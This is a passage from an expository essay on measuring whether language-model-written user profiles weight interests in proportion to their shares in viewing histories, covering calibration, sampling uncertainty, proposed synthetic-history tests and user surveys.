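where s(I) is the sum of the recommender's scores for the items and λ sets the importance of calibration. It builds the list one film at a time, always adding the film that improves this total most. In Steck's test on MovieLens, raising λ from 0 to 0.95 cut the average divergence of 50-film lists from 0.185 to 0.037, while the fraction of held-out films on the lists fell only from 46.4% to 45.3%. Lists of ten had less room. With λ at 0.8, their divergence fell from 0.677 to 0.128, but the fraction of held-out films they contained also dropped, from 20.9% to 17.0%.

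A developer could adapt this to profiles by generating several and keeping the one whose extracted weights are closest to the shares. This proposal would work only as well as the method for extracting weights.

### How much could be chance?

The viewer watched exactly 5 chess videos out of 100, so chess's share of the record is certain. The uncertainty arises when someone treats the record as a sample of a lasting habit. If each viewing were an independent draw from that habit, these underlying rates would be compatible with the counts at the usual 95% level:

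| Events in 100 | Compatible rates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 60 | 50% to 70% |

A single event could come from someone who watches chess anywhere from once in 4,000 viewings to once in 18. If a profile gives chess 10% when the recorded share is 5%, it doubles the recorded share, but its ratio to the viewer's underlying rate could be anywhere from 0.9 to 6. Real viewings also come in bursts, and five chess videos in one evening are weaker evidence of a habit than five on different evenings, so the true ranges are wider than those in the table.

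Steck mentions statistical tests for whether two sets of proportions differ by more than chance, including Fisher's exact test and the faster G-test, but suggests ignoring sample size and comparing the proportions directly. That is reasonable for a main interest, but for a rare one a researcher should also show the range or pool many users. If 400 people had 100 viewings each and 400 of the 40,000 viewings were chess, the average rate would be between about 0.9% and 1.1%. This could show that a model over-weights chess on average, even if the result for any one person remained uncertain.

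### Histories with known shares

A researcher can avoid sampling noise by inventing the histories. *WASP* (2026), a paper on keeping personalised models up to date, does this with films. Each synthetic user likes or dislikes each of four genres (horror, comedy, romance and science fiction), and the first part of the history has two films per genre. The right answer is known in advance, but because every genre is equally frequent at that stage, the set-up can't show how a model treats a rare genre.

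A researcher could test that by keeping 95 viewings of cooking, football and travel fixed and adding 0, 1, 5, 20 or 95 chess videos, so that chess makes up 0%, 1%, 5%, 17% or 50% of the total. Each category should take a turn as the rare one, since a model might treat chess differently from cooking for reasons unrelated to frequency. With 5 counts, 4 categories and 20 profiles for each combination, the test needs 400 profiles. The AlignXplore+ study, which varied the share of inserted films, is a partial precedent.

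Shuffling the entries tests the effect of order. If chess gets 5% when its videos are scattered through the history and 15% when they come last, the model is giving extra weight to recent or nearby text.

Swapping the names of categories would test whether familiar words get more weight. The researcher would write one history with 60 cooking videos and 5 bell-ringing videos, and another with the numbers reversed and the titles changed to match. Zhang and colleagues model the suspected effect by including a term λ log f in the log-probability of naming a category, where f is how often the name appears in training text. If "cooking" were 100 times as common as "bell-ringing", a λ of 0.1 would raise its odds by a factor of 1.6. They use the formula in a proof and do not estimate λ, so the size of the effect is unknown.

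Simpler checks test whether a system uses the history at all. *Learning to Rank Explanations for Recommendation with Language Models* (2026) replaced each user's history with another user's of the same length, and the ranking score fell by 5.7 to 13.2 points. *APeB* (2026), a benchmark for shopping assistants, replaced the true histories with shuffled ones. DeepSeek-R1's success rate at picking the right item fell only from 24.2% to 21.9% across 500 sessions, a difference that could be due to chance. If a model hardly uses the history, its profile weights can't follow the shares except by chance.

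| Test | What it can show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Invented histories with known likes | Whether a model recovers the preferences | Published, with equal counts at the start (*WASP*) |
| Another user's history | Whether the output depends on the history | Published (*Learning to Rank Explanations for Recommendation with Language Models*) |
| One preference edited in the profile | Whether a recommender follows the profile | Published (Zhou and colleagues) |
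| One category's count changed | How profile weight responds to share | Proposal, with a partial precedent |
| Entries shuffled | Effect of order on the profile | Proposal |
| Category names exchanged | Effect of familiar words | Proposal |
| The last three tests, before and after preference training | Effect of that training | Proposal |

None of the published tests in the table compares a model before and after preference training. That comparison would be practical with open models such as Tulu 3 and OLMo-2, whose developers release a version from each training stage. Every version would receive the same invented histories, instructions and length limit. Half the prompts should include a table of the correct counts, so that a change in counting ability isn't mistaken for a change in preference. The key comparison is between the supervised fine-tuned version and the preference-trained version,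 because a base model may not write usable profiles.

### Plotting weight against share

The results are easiest to read as a plot, with each category's share on the horizontal axis and its profile weight on the vertical axis. A proportionate profile puts every point on the diagonal. A convenient way to describe departures is to suppose that weight is proportional to share raised to a power b. A b of 1 is proportionate, 0 is completely flat, and 2 is steep:

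| Share | Flat (b = 0) | Partly flat (b = 0.5) | Steep (b = 2) | Cut-off at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 43% | 83% | 71% |
| 25% | 25% | 28% | 14% | 29% |
| 10% | 25% | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| 5% | 25% | 12% | 0.6% | 0% |

A flat line means the profile lists interests without showing how large each one is. Failed counting or a reward for naming as many interests as possible could produce this. A steep line means the profile exaggerates the main interest and shrinks the others. Optimisation against a reward can exaggerate common outputs in the same way. With a cut-off, categories below some share disappear from the profile, and the remaining categories divide the missing weight.

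A cut-off may be deliberate. Evidence thresholds such as GISTBench's create one, as does the filter in *CLEAR*, Meta's system for showing people their inferred interests. Requiring at least three supporting events in *CLEAR* raised the fraction of interests that matched a reference profile from 69.9% to 77.4%, but lowered the fraction of reference interests that remained from 46.2% to 28.7%. A short word limit can also create a cut-off. A researcher can check for this by allowing more words and seeing whether the cut-off moves.

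Averages can hide errors in individual profiles. If the true share for chess is 5%, and half the profiles omit it while the other half give it 10%, the average lies exactly on the diagonal although every profile is wrong. The plot should therefore show individual profiles, and the report should give the percentage of profiles that omit each category. Omissions also need to be treated separately because the power formula never gives a weight of exactly zero.

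The last step, comparing errors by rarity, requires a definition of "rare". Zhang and colleagues sort categories into thirds by how common they are across all users. That can reveal popularity bias, but it puts bell-ringing in the rare group even for someone who watches little else. Sorting categories by their share of each user's own viewing shows whether a profile loses minor interests. Using both methods would show whether a model represents a minor interest in football more accurately than an equally minor one in bell-ringing.

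### Later behaviour and the user's own view

A researcher can also compare a profile with what the person does next. The researcher splits the history by date, has the model write a profile from the earlier part, and compares the profile's weights with the shares in the later part. This tests whether the profile describes something lasting. A mismatch could mean that the profile was badly written or that the person's taste changed, so the researcher also needs the shares counted from the earlier part as a baseline. If those shares predict the later ones just as badly, the mismatch isn't due to how the profile was written.

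Chance affects this test too. Suppose many viewers have an underlying chess rate of 5%. Some will happen to have 8 chess videos in their first 100, and an accurate profile will report 8%. In their next 100 viewings they will average 5 chess videos, so the accurate profile will seem to over-weight chess by 60%.

The score also has to compare whole distributions, because a profile that left out minor interests would score higher on next-item accuracy, as in Steck's romance and action example.

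Only the user can say what the behaviour meant. For *CLEAR*, 393 people rated 7,261 of the displayed interests and called about 88.5% of them accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% reflected things they had viewed without being interested, and another 29% reflected passing interests. Counting events would have supported many of the rejected interests, because people had in fact viewed the material.

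However, ratings of displayed interests can't show what is missing. In a separate test, Meta's researchers asked users to confirm proposed interests and add any the system had missed. The first ten interests from the company's small specialised model were 81% correct but covered only 29% of the full list, partly because ten entries can't cover all of a longer list. Neither test measured how much each interest mattered.

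An overall rating doesn't show which category has the wrong weight, even when researchers adjust ratings with decoy profiles, as Sguerra and colleagues did. A more useful survey would ask people, before they see the profile, to divide 100 points among the categories twice, once for how they spend their time and once for what they would like more of. Comparing the first answer with the log would show how well people know their own habits. The second answer would reveal interests that play counts can't, such as the Deezer listener's carioca funk.
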